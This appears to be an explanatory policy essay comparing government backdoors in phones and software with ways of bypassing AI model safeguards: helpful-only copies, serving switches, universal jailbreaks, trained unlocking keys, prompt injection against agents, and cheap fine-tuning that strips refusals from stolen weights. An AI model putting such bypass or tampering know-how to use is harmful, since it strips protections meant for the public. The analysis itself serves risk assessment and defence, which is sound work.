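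The largest known case is in the United States, where a 1994 law requires telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers working for China, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several carriers and may have reached the systems that handle these orders. The next month, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information related to court-ordered surveillance. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine affected carriers. Federal officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, although the FBI had complained about encryption for years.

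The Salt Typhoon hackers broke into the carriers' networks generally, and a carrier without any wiretap system would still have had call records to steal. The wiretap systems added a concentrated source of information about whom the American government was watching, and their owners failed to keep a foreign government away from it. The official statements therefore support a narrower claim than the one Salt Typhoon is often cited to prove, that a backdoor for police becomes a backdoor for spies.

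### Theft, resale and a dishonest manager

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. On April 14, 2017, it released EternalBlue, an exploit that used a flaw in Microsoft's Windows to break into computers. Four weeks later, malicious software called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, scrambling files and demanding payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

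The NSA contributed to WannaCry in two ways. It reportedly kept the flaw secret for more than five years while using it, which left Windows users exposed to anyone else who found it. It also built a reliable tool to exploit the flaw and then lost control of it, so WannaCry's makers did not have to write their own. Microsoft had released a fix in March 2017, a month before the leak, so WannaCry hit computers whose owners had not installed it. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

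An owner can also lose a tool by using it, because running software on an adversary's computer gives the adversary a chance to copy it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had begun using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have captured the tools from an attack and rebuilt them.

Bypass tools sometimes escape without being stolen. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces devices that extract data from phones. In 2019, *Forbes* found used ones on eBay for $100 to $1,000, compared with about $6,000 new. A security researcher who bought several found that they still held records of the phones police had searched. Cellebrite reminded its customers that they were not allowed to resell the devices. The danger to other phone owners was limited, because a buyer needed the phone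 in hand and old devices worked mainly on old phones. But the case shows how little control a maker has over a product once thousands of customers own it.

In October 2025, Peter Williams, the former general manager of Trenchant, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from the company. Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the United States and allied governments. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams sold at least eight exploits or parts of exploits to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, and prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison.

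The following month, Google described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits called Coruna. Google had first seen parts of it used by a customer of a surveillance company, then by suspected Russian spies targeting Ukrainians, and later by criminals operating from China. Two former L3Harris employees told *TechCrunch* that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. Nobody has publicly proved that it got out through Williams's sales. The kit did not work on iPhones with up-to-date software. Its path from government supplier to ordinary criminals is close to what Apple warned about in 2016.

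### Finding the same flaw independently

An exploit relies on a flaw present in every copy of somebody else's product, so an agency could guard its exploit perfectly and still lose its advantage if another researcher found the flaw. How often this happens matters to governments because they have to decide whether to report a flaw to the maker or keep it for their own use.

Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied this question for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They obtained records, covering 2002 to 2016, of more than 200 exploits for zero-day flaws, which had no public fix. The records came from a private group of researchers they code-named BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart thought the collection was fairly typical of what an advanced government might hold.

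One estimate assumes an owner who reviewed the stockpile once a year and threw out any flaw that had become public. In the median year, other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the remaining flaws before the next review. With a review every 90 days, the median fell to 0.87%. When the 14 years were treated as a single period and nothing was thrown out, the share rose to about 40%. A claim that rediscovery is rare or common therefore means little unless it includes a length of time.

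Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long an exploit lasts. Many of BUSBY's flaws were still secret when the data ended, so averaging only the known lifetimes would have given too low a figure. They used a method common in medical research, where some patients outlive the study, and assumed that the chance of discovery stays constant over time. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, they estimated an average life of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.39 to 8.84 years). A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

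The 5.76% and the 6.9 years are often quoted together, but they are hard to reconcile. If others find flaws at a constant rate and the average life is 6.9 years, they must find about 13% of them each year, more than twice 5.76%. Part of the explanation may be that 5.76% is a median, which gives little weight to a few years with many discoveries, and the yearly rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. The yearly calculation also covered 192 exploits, including some that the estimate of lifetimes left out. The longer an owner expects to hold a flaw, the less the 5.76% should reassure them. On the 6.9-year estimate, others would know about half of such flaws within five years.

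Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public and company records of flaws that people had reported to software makers. They took 2,679 serious flaws and counted how many had reports from at least two separate parties. In total, 340 did, or 12.7%, with large differences between products:

| Software | Period | Flaws studied | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
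| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. Two groups found Heartbleed, the library's most famous flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

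These are revised figures, and the originals still circulate. Schneier announced the first version in July 2017, in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. It estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year. It also suggested that up to a third of all zero-day flaws that attackers were caught using each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the American government kept secret. Within weeks, *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) corrected both claims. Many of the Chrome duplicates had come from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The claim about government flaws was "at best, a thought experiment", because nobody outside the agencies knows what they hold.

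Even after the correction, the rate is about double RAND's 5.76%. The two studies counted different events. RAND began with flaws that a private group had found and kept secret, then counted how many somebody else later published. Herr and colleagues began with flaws that somebody had already reported, then looked for a second report before the maker released a fix. After a fix, there is little reason to report the flaw again, so their method usually covers only weeks or months. It also misses flaws found by criminals, who don't report them. Both problems lower the estimate.

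The type of flaw probably has the opposite effect. Many people hunt for flaws in Chrome and Android to collect rewards, often with the same automatic tools, so they tend to find the flaws those tools can detect. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws that would make good weapons, and may have searched harder places by hand. Herr and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their discoveries were not fully independent, since a published flaw draws other researchers to the same part of a program.

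BUSBY's exploits seem the closer match to a government's stockpile, but there are far fewer of them and the data are not public. The head of Exodus Intelligence, a company that sells zero-day flaws, reports shorter lifetimes. He says in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average is closer to one year and the maximum about three, though he was speaking from experience and gave no data.

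The NSA leak provides a small check. Herr and colleagues report that others had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in it. They advise treating this 20% rate with scepticism, since nobody knows what share of the NSA's collection had leaked or how typical the leaked part was.

Neither study measured how often two governments secretly hold the same flaw, which is the figure the NSA would most want. Ablon and Bogart suggest the rate could be higher than their estimate, because governments may look for similar flaws with similar methods. It could also be lower, because a government that already has a few ways into a product has less reason to look for more.

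Rediscovery also applies only to flaws that outsiders can look for. A researcher who studies Windows long enough may find the same flaw the NSA found. But an outsider would have to steal Apple's signing key, because it is a random number far too large to guess and studying an iPhone won't reveal it.

### Why the leaks give no rate

No figure comparable to RAND's exists for theft and takeover, because nobody knows how many tools have stayed secret. Leaks make the news, but owners have no reason to announce that a tool stayed secret until it was obsolete. American carriers have run wiretap systems for about three decades, and other countries have similar ones. Known takeovers are few compared with the number of systems, but there is no count of the systems or of attempts to break into them from which to estimate a probability.

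The known cases may also undercount the losses. Juniper's altered code went undetected for three years, and Williams sold exploits for about as long. The Athens wiretaps came to light only because some text messages failed, an error a more careful intruder might have avoided. A spy agency that acquires a rival's tool will usually keep it secret. Public cases therefore leave out both the tools that never escaped and the thefts that never came to light, and there is no way to tell which omission is larger.

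Signing keys are the best evidence that some secrets can be kept for a long time. Apple has relied on them since the iPhone's early years, and nobody has publicly shown that one leaked. Attackers have an enormous incentive to steal one, so lack of interest is unlikely to explain the absence of known leaks.

Other large companies have done worse. In 2022, Google found malicious Android apps signed with genuine keys belonging to Samsung, LG and the chipmaker MediaTek. Such a signature could give an app very broad control of a phone. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials and read email at more than 20 organisations, including the US State Department. The key was used to approve logins rather than software, but Microsoft had as much reason to protect it as Apple has to protect its own. A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft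 still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

On this record, even an expert, well-funded owner can't assume a secret tool is safe. The NSA lost its tools, and so did a company whose business depended on keeping its tools secret. That doesn't mean every tool escapes. Most of the tools that did had been used against targets, sold to many customers, installed in many places or left within reach of a manager with wide access. This fits Landau's warning against making Apple's signatures routine, although a handful of cases that happened to become public can't show how much each extra user or copy adds to the risk.

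## When does a bypass weaken copies it has never touched?

Some tools would endanger far more people than others if they leaked. EternalBlue worked on every Windows computer whose owner had not installed Microsoft's fix, whereas the software the FBI wanted from Apple would have worked on one phone. AI developers' means of bypassing safeguards vary in the same way. The danger of each depends on how likely it is to leak, what someone who obtained it could do with it, and which copies of the model they could use it on.

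### Two meanings of security

Harm is damage that has already happened, while risk is the chance of future damage multiplied by its size. A helpful-only version of a model that has spent a year on a developer's server without incident has done no harm, but it may have posed a serious risk the whole time. Neither the lack of incidents nor the possibility of theft is enough to show how large that risk is.

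People also use "security" in two senses. It can mean how a single copy responds to everything a person might send it, or how secure that copy is against a particular set of attackers, which also depends on what they know, own and can afford. For example, a burglar who copies a house key makes the house less secure against him without changing the lock.

A bypass can weaken copies it has never touched, but only in the second sense, and only if it works on them. When a developer trains a helpful-only version, the public model's weights and classifiers don't change, so each public copy is as secure as before in the first sense. The same is true when somebody discovers a jailbreak, because the flaw was already there, but the public model is now less secure against anyone who knows about the jailbreak.

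Galligan argues the opposite in *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through*, an essay about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. He says a version of Claude with its limits removed is a backdoor, whatever its makers intend, because other people could copy, steal or demand it. His examples include a specially trained model, a setting that changes what the model refuses, and access controls that skip logging. He is right that outsiders might get hold of any of these, but he treats them as one vulnerability even though they would not expose the same copies of the model.

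### Measuring the added risk

The risk that a bypass adds over a year is the product of three numbers:

added risk = (chance that an attacker obtains the bypass) × (chance that the attacker then misuses it) × (harm beyond the attacker's best alternative)

An attacker can get a bypass by stealing it, buying it, working for the developer or, if it is a jailbreak, finding it independently.

The chance of misuse applies only to people who have already obtained the bypass, and they may be unusual. A spy who spent months breaking into a developer's network probably has a plan for using it, while a contractor who finds an unfiltered account by accident may do nothing with it. Misuse can also fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the models OpenAI released in July, states that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that OpenAI's safeguards put barriers along the whole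 chain.

The third number is the easiest to forget. If a stolen model would let an attacker do 100 units of damage, but the same attacker could do 90 with a model anyone can download, the theft adds only 10 units. The right comparison also differs between attackers, since a state's hacking service has its own experts and a novice has almost nothing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, described the choice of baseline as an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

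Nobody can confidently estimate all three numbers for a real bypass. The measure is still useful because a bypass adds no risk if any of them is zero, and because people who disagree about the risk have to say which number they dispute.

### Four kinds of bypass

The table applies the measure to four designs. The last column shows which copies become less secure against an attacker who has the bypass.

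| Design | How an attacker could obtain it | What misuse then requires | Harm beyond the best alternative | Other copies it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unsafeguarded copy | Stealing the weights, or getting into the servers that run them | Computers able to run the model, or continued access to the developer's | Large if no available model is as capable | None |
| Switch in the serving system | Stealing or abusing a login, or exploiting a mistake in the access checks | Continued access, until the developer notices | Just as large, but only while access lasts | Every copy whose safeguards the stolen login controls |
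| Universal jailbreak | Finding it, buying it, or stealing the developer's notes | An ordinary account | Depends on how much ability it unblocks | Every copy with the flaw, until a fix |
| Unlocking key trained into the weights | Learning it from a user, a log or a leak | Access to any copy that accepts it | Depends on what the key unlocks | Every copy with those weights, until the developer replaces them |

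A separate unsafeguarded copy, such as the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, is the clearest case of a bypass that does not directly weaken other copies. Stealing it does not change how Fable 5.1 answers anyone else. It could weaken the public model indirectly, because a helpful-only model can help find jailbreaks, and Anthropic uses one as its automated attacker. But a thief who already had a capable model without refusals would have little reason to look for jailbreaks in another. The indirect risk matters more with someone who has brief access and could leave with a jailbreak but not the weights.

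A switch in the serving system determines which customers get Fable 5.1 and which get Mythos 5.1. Someone who steals a vetted customer's login gets only that customer's reduced safeguards, but someone who steals an administrator's login might be able to lift the safeguards for any account on the service. The safeguards on every copy served there therefore depend on how well the developer protects its most powerful logins. Copies that another company serves through a separate access system don't necessarily share this risk.

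Turning off the safeguards that the switch controls can help an attacker a great deal. Kumari reports in *Explained* that, in Anthropic's tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, its classifiers cut the attackers' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Those classifiers were an early version, but the gap gives an idea of how much protection one setting can remove. Such a setting can also fail without a thief, as when the internal flag left Anthropic's blocking and logging off for eleven months. However, a developer that notices a stolen login can cancel it at once, which it can't do with stolen weights.

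A universal jailbreak is knowledge that works on every copy with the same weights and the same outer safeguards. It is more like EternalBlue than a backdoor, because the developer did not put the flaw there and outsiders can find it by studying the product. A developer that serves its own model can protect against a jailbreak much more easily than Microsoft could protect Windows. Microsoft published its fix two months before WannaCry but had to wait for millions of owners to install it, while the developer can protect every customer by updating a classifier once. Nobody can protect every user of an open-weight model this way.

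Only one of these designs, an unlocking key trained into the weights, changes the public copies. In an early example, *SudoLM* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a language model to share restricted knowledge, such as specialised medical information, only when a request included a secret key, so that qualified users could get it without opening it to everyone. Because access depends only on the key, a key leaked from one authorised user works for anyone, on every copy. Replacing it means retraining the model and replacing all the copies.

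A developer could reduce this danger on its own servers by deleting the key from requests from unauthorised accounts. But then the serving system would control who can use the bypass, and the key in the weights would add little except a way past the safeguards if that system failed. The design makes more sense for models that run on customers' own machines, where the developer has no serving system to rely on, but those are also the copies it would find hardest to replace.

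Astra's adjustable refusal boundary is perhaps the closest thing to a key in a current commercial model. If the setting can only make Astra stricter, a flagged user who forged it would get the same treatment as ordinary users. If it could also make Astra more permissive, it would be much more like a key.

### Where the phone comparison fails

Of the four designs, the key in the weights is the most like a phone backdoor. Ozzie's plan would also have built a means of access into every phone before sale, with one secret that worked on all of them. The AI version is worse in one respect, because a customer has to type SudoLM's key to use it, whereas Ozzie's private key would have stayed in the maker's vault.

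The switch is more like Apple's signing key, because it lets the developer make exceptions without changing the public product. Landau's warning about routine use applies to it directly, since each vetted customer adds a login to protect and an application that staff must check for fraud.

A separate helpful-only model, like the San Bernardino tool, leaves other people's copies alone, but it would be more dangerous if stolen. A thief could have used Apple's signed software only to unlock a phone the FBI already had, while a stolen helpful-only model could be used anywhere the thief had the computers to run it. The phone comparison is misleading for this design because it warns of damage to other copies, which would not happen, and distracts from the danger of the stolen model itself.

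In all four designs, the number of weakened copies matters less than it would with phones. A phone's lock protects its owner from strangers, so a backdoor in ten million phones creates ten million possible victims. A model's safeguards protect other people from the model's user, and somebody who wants help with a weapon needs only one copy that will give it. Weakening ten million copies is therefore not ten million times as bad as weakening one. The risk depends on how easily the attacker can reach a compliant copy and how capable that copy is.

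This is also why one company's safeguards can't protect the public on their own. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that overall security depends heavily on the weakest advanced models an attacker can access.

AI agents are a partial exception. A customer's agent may read web pages, emails and files, and an attacker can hide instructions in them, a technique called prompt injection. The user is then the victim, as a phone's owner is, and every additional copy with the flaw is another target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, is particularly strong at finding such attacks. A stolen collection of GPT-Red's successful attacks would threaten users of OpenAI's agents much as EternalBlue threatened Windows users, until OpenAI blocked those attacks.

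Encryption also holds up far better than trained refusals against someone who possesses the product. A thief with an encrypted phone still needs the key, but one with a model's weights can train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, without ever learning an unlocking key. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to hide some abilities unless a request contained a password, and a little further training on good examples was often enough to bring the abilities back without the password.

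Galligan accepts part of this. He writes that encryption is exact, while a model's limits are fuzzy and people can get around them in other ways. He thinks this makes exceptions more dangerous, because every government and agency will demand its own. He may be right about the politics, but as a claim about security this seems backwards. The easier it is to get past a public model's safeguards by other means, the less an attacker gains from stealing the exception.

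### Can a search for jailbreaks make things worse?

A developer that looks for jailbreaks builds up a collection that would be dangerous if malicious people got hold of it. Whether the collection raises or lowers risk depends mostly on what the developer does with it, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose outsiders have a 6% chance each year of finding a particular jailbreak. A discovery leads to misuse half the time, and that misuse does 100 units more harm than the best alternative would. If the developer never searches for the jailbreak, the expected harm is 0.06 × 0.5 × 100, or 3 units a year.

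Suppose the developer finds the same jailbreak and keeps a record of it. The record might leak, which adds one percentage point to the chance that an attacker gets the jailbreak. If the developer leaves the flaw alone, expected harm rises to 3.5. With a fix that stops 80% of uses, it falls to 0.7. The fix would have to stop only one use in seven to bring expected harm back to what it would have been without the search.

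The sums look different for a jailbreak so obscure that outsiders have only a 0.5% chance of finding it:

| What the developer does | Expected harm if outsiders' chance is 6% | Expected harm if outsiders' chance is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 3 | 0.25 |
| Finds the jailbreak and leaves it | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| Finds it, and a fix stops 50% of uses | 1.75 | 0.375 |
| Finds it, and a fix stops 80% of uses | 0.7 | 0.15 |

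For the obscure jailbreak, most of the danger comes from the developer's own record of it. A fix has to stop two thirds of the uses to bring expected harm down to what it would have been without the search. A fix that stops only half leaves expected harm above that level.

The example assumes that the developer finds the same jailbreak that outsiders would have found. If it finds a different one, fixing it may not block theirs. Rediscovery rates for software flaws suggest that the overlap between what the developer and outsiders find could be anywhere from small to substantial, depending on how people search, but those rates may not apply to jailbreaks. A fix may also help more than the example assumes, by blocking related attacks that nobody has found yet.

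Real searches are now large enough to turn up both kinds of jailbreak. Before and around the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI dedicated over 700,000 "A100e GPU hours" to finding universal jailbreaks automatically. That is about 80 years of work for a single processor equivalent to Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI data centres. Human experts and outside testers also searched. OpenAI says that it will keep the automated search running while the models are in use, and that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, works on a fix and tests again.

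The number of hours measures effort rather than success, since a search that finds nothing can take as long as one that finds hundreds of jailbreaks.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what outsiders would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 for the first working one, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for those two at more than $14,200.

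These results could overstate or understate how vulnerable a model is. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that they are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. A model that resisted FAR.AI's basic techniques may still be vulnerable to better ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

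Still, better safeguards make a developer's private collection of jailbreaks more valuable to steal. A list of Grok 4.5's universal jailbreaks would have saved a thief about $58, so a leak would have added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. A universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would have saved more than $14,200, possibly far more.

OpenAI's search was also much bigger than FAR.AI's. At an assumed price of one dollar an hour, it would have cost $700,000, about 50 times the cost of FAR.AI's failed attempt to break GPT-5.6 Sol. A search on that scale may find jailbreaks that few outsiders could afford to look for. Those jailbreaks need the most reliable fixes and the most careful storage.

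### The order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government responded to a reported bypass by having a model withdrawn from everyone. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a few partners in its cyber-defence programme, Project Glasswing. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordering the company to cut off both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

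Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

The reason was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the companies that had tested Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

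Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers were blocking as a precaution. It had set these classifiers more cautiously than any earlier model's, so they blocked more harmless requests.

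The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but which also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

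Officials described the events differently. According to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), one told Axios that another company had claimed to have jailbroken the "Mythos" model, and that Anthropic had declined to pause the release when the administration pressed it to do so earlier. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. But a person close to Anthropic told teiss, a cybersecurity news site, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. These accounts may be compatible, since different officials could have given different answers.

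Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of users. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* covers this objection and the reported threat of prosecution. CyberScoop describes sharp criticism from researchers and industry analysts. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) was more cautious in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judging the government's legal authority plausible but the facts still unclear.

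Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, or that their technique worked on the public model. The dispute is over the third number in the measure, the harm beyond what an attacker could do with the best alternative. That number was large if the bypass opened abilities that no other available model had, and a fast shutdown was then at least defensible. But if Haiku 4.5 could do the same work, the number was close to zero, and taking Fable 5 offline would have done almost nothing to stop an attacker, who could have switched models immediately.

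Anthropic gave the more specific of the two accounts, naming the models it tested and describing what each could do. But Anthropic had a product to get back on sale, and it compared only the results in Amazon's report. A technique can often do more than its first demonstration shows, so this one might have produced other results that the weaker models couldn't match. The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't settle the matter either, because it came after the new classifier. Amazon told Fox Business that it does not share the details of its discussions with governments.

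The order also went further than was needed to address the reported bypass. Anthropic already let Mythos 5's partners use it with reduced safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's classifiers gave them little new. Cutting off Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials were worried about what the underlying model could do for any foreign user, with or without a jailbreak.

### How to rate a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that developers and officials had no shared way to say how bad a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale with five levels, from informational to critical. The Frontier Model Forum followed with its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Kumari covered on November 9. Both cover jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and both use four criteria. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains how the Forum scores each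 one from zero to three:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Zero means no improvement on existing models and tools, and three means roughly what the model could do with no safeguards.
- **Capability scope**, which Anthropic calls breadth, is the range of tasks it works for. Zero means one specific action or target, and three means at least two unrelated kinds of attack.
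- **Ease of deployment**, or ease of weaponisation in Anthropic's draft, is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack. Zero means that an expert has to steer the model throughout, and three means that a novice can set off an automated attack.
- **Ease of discovery** is how easily an attacker can get the technique. Zero means that finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or special equipment, and three means that anyone can look it up.

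These criteria largely overlap with the three-part measure. Discovery and deployment affect how likely an attacker is to obtain the jailbreak and succeed with it, while gain and scope affect how much harm follows. Scope also affects the chance of success, because an attack usually takes several steps and a broad jailbreak is more likely to help with all of them.

Anthropic's draft adds the four scores together, whereas the measure multiplies. The difference is small because each level on the scale is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding points is roughly equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Under the draft, scoring also stops if capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is classed as merely informational, however easy it is to find or use. The Amazon technique would be classed this way if Anthropic's account of it is right.

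That result deserves some suspicion, since Anthropic wrote the draft just after an order it thought unjustified. Anthropic is also a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the second. Even so, the rule is sound, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk. It is harder to decide whether a jailbreak gives them anything new, and a company that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in the answer.

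Anthropic's draft rule for discoverability affects how jailbreaks found in internal searches are scored, because a jailbreak gets zero on this criterion if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That is reasonable on the day of the report, but the jailbreak could leak later, and the score doesn't measure how well the reporter protects it. The draft limits this problem because a zero for discoverability doesn't cancel the other three scores, and reviewers can raise the final level but never lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no fix in prospect.

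Scores can also fall with time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, an old unsafeguarded model becomes less dangerous as public models catch up with it, although by then its developer will usually have a newer one.

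The Forum is taking comments on its framework until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on it before then. The current version makes it hard for a developer to do without an unsafeguarded model. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it brings the model close to what it could do without safeguards, and the direct way to find that out is to run the model without them.

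## What does an unsafeguarded version add for someone who steals a model?

A helpful-only version lets a developer measure what its model can do, but a thief who copied it would have a model with almost no refusals to get past. A thief who stole the ordinary weights would also avoid the safeguards that run outside the model, and could remove the refusals with further training. If that training is easy, a helpful-only version saves the thief little work, and nearly all the danger comes from a theft of the weights, whichever version is stolen.

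### How much it costs to remove refusals

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews early research which found that safeguards could be removed cheaply. One study undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses a model's abilities without removing them. A thief therefore doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

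Safeguards are no harder to remove from newer models, at least among those that outsiders can download. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine ways of tampering with 21 open-weight models. They graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that complied and were specific and convincing. For their main results, they counted only tampered versions that lost no more than a tenth of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

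All 21 models could be pushed above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) reached 0.86 to 0.90. Researchers had trained five of the 21 specifically to resist tampering, but only one of those did noticeably better, cutting the worst score by 0.12. That model was much poorer to begin with, scoring about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the version without the defence.

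Most of these models were tiny compared with Astra or Fable 5.1. Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller trial on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which reached 0.86 to 0.93, so there is no sign that size alone protects a model. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss supports the same conclusion. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test before release. There is therefore little public evidence on strong models.

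### What the thief still has to do

Removing safeguards can damage the model. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the most harmful answers, ignoring general ability, one model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model will agree to help with a weapon but may not be able to help much. A thief can avoid this by trying different settings and testing the results, as Hossain and colleagues did. A failed attempt wastes only time, because the thief still has the original files.

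Each attempt would cost more with a frontier model. The thief would need enough computers to retrain it, which usually takes more memory than running it, and software that works with the model's unpublished design. Nobody has published an estimate of the cost. Retraining the model is probably easy for a state's hacking service and beyond most individuals working alone.

However, only one person has to succeed in removing the refusals, because others can download the modified model without knowing how it was modified. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the West Point military academy, reports that modified open-weight models have almost no guardrails. If stolen weights reached the public internet, the refusals would protect against unskilled users only until somebody posted a version without them.

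A helpful-only version would therefore save a capable thief some time and some risk of botching the removal of safeguards. Other internal versions might offer more. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting internal models, describes two that OpenAI made for vetted cyber defenders. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Cyber to have additional hacking abilities and fewer restrictions. GPT-5.5 Cyber is mainly more permissive, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

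Someone who stole a version like GPT-5.4 Cyber would get the results of specialised training that might be hard to reproduce. The benefit would depend on how well the training worked. OpenAI's attempt to add hacking skill to gpt-oss, for example, achieved little.

### Knowledge the model never learned

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Language models learn most of their facts during pretraining, when they are trained to predict a very large collection of text. If the developer removes documents containing dangerous knowledge before this stage, the finished model may never learn it. A helpful-only version made from the same pretrained model won't know it either.

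In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (August 2025) tested this idea with biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One was trained on all the text. For the others, software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

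O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on fairly harmless biology related to weapons knowledge, not on real weapons knowledge. They discarded questions that a model could answer from clues in the wording of the choices. When they scored each possible answer separately, so that the models could not compare the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on general tests outside biology.

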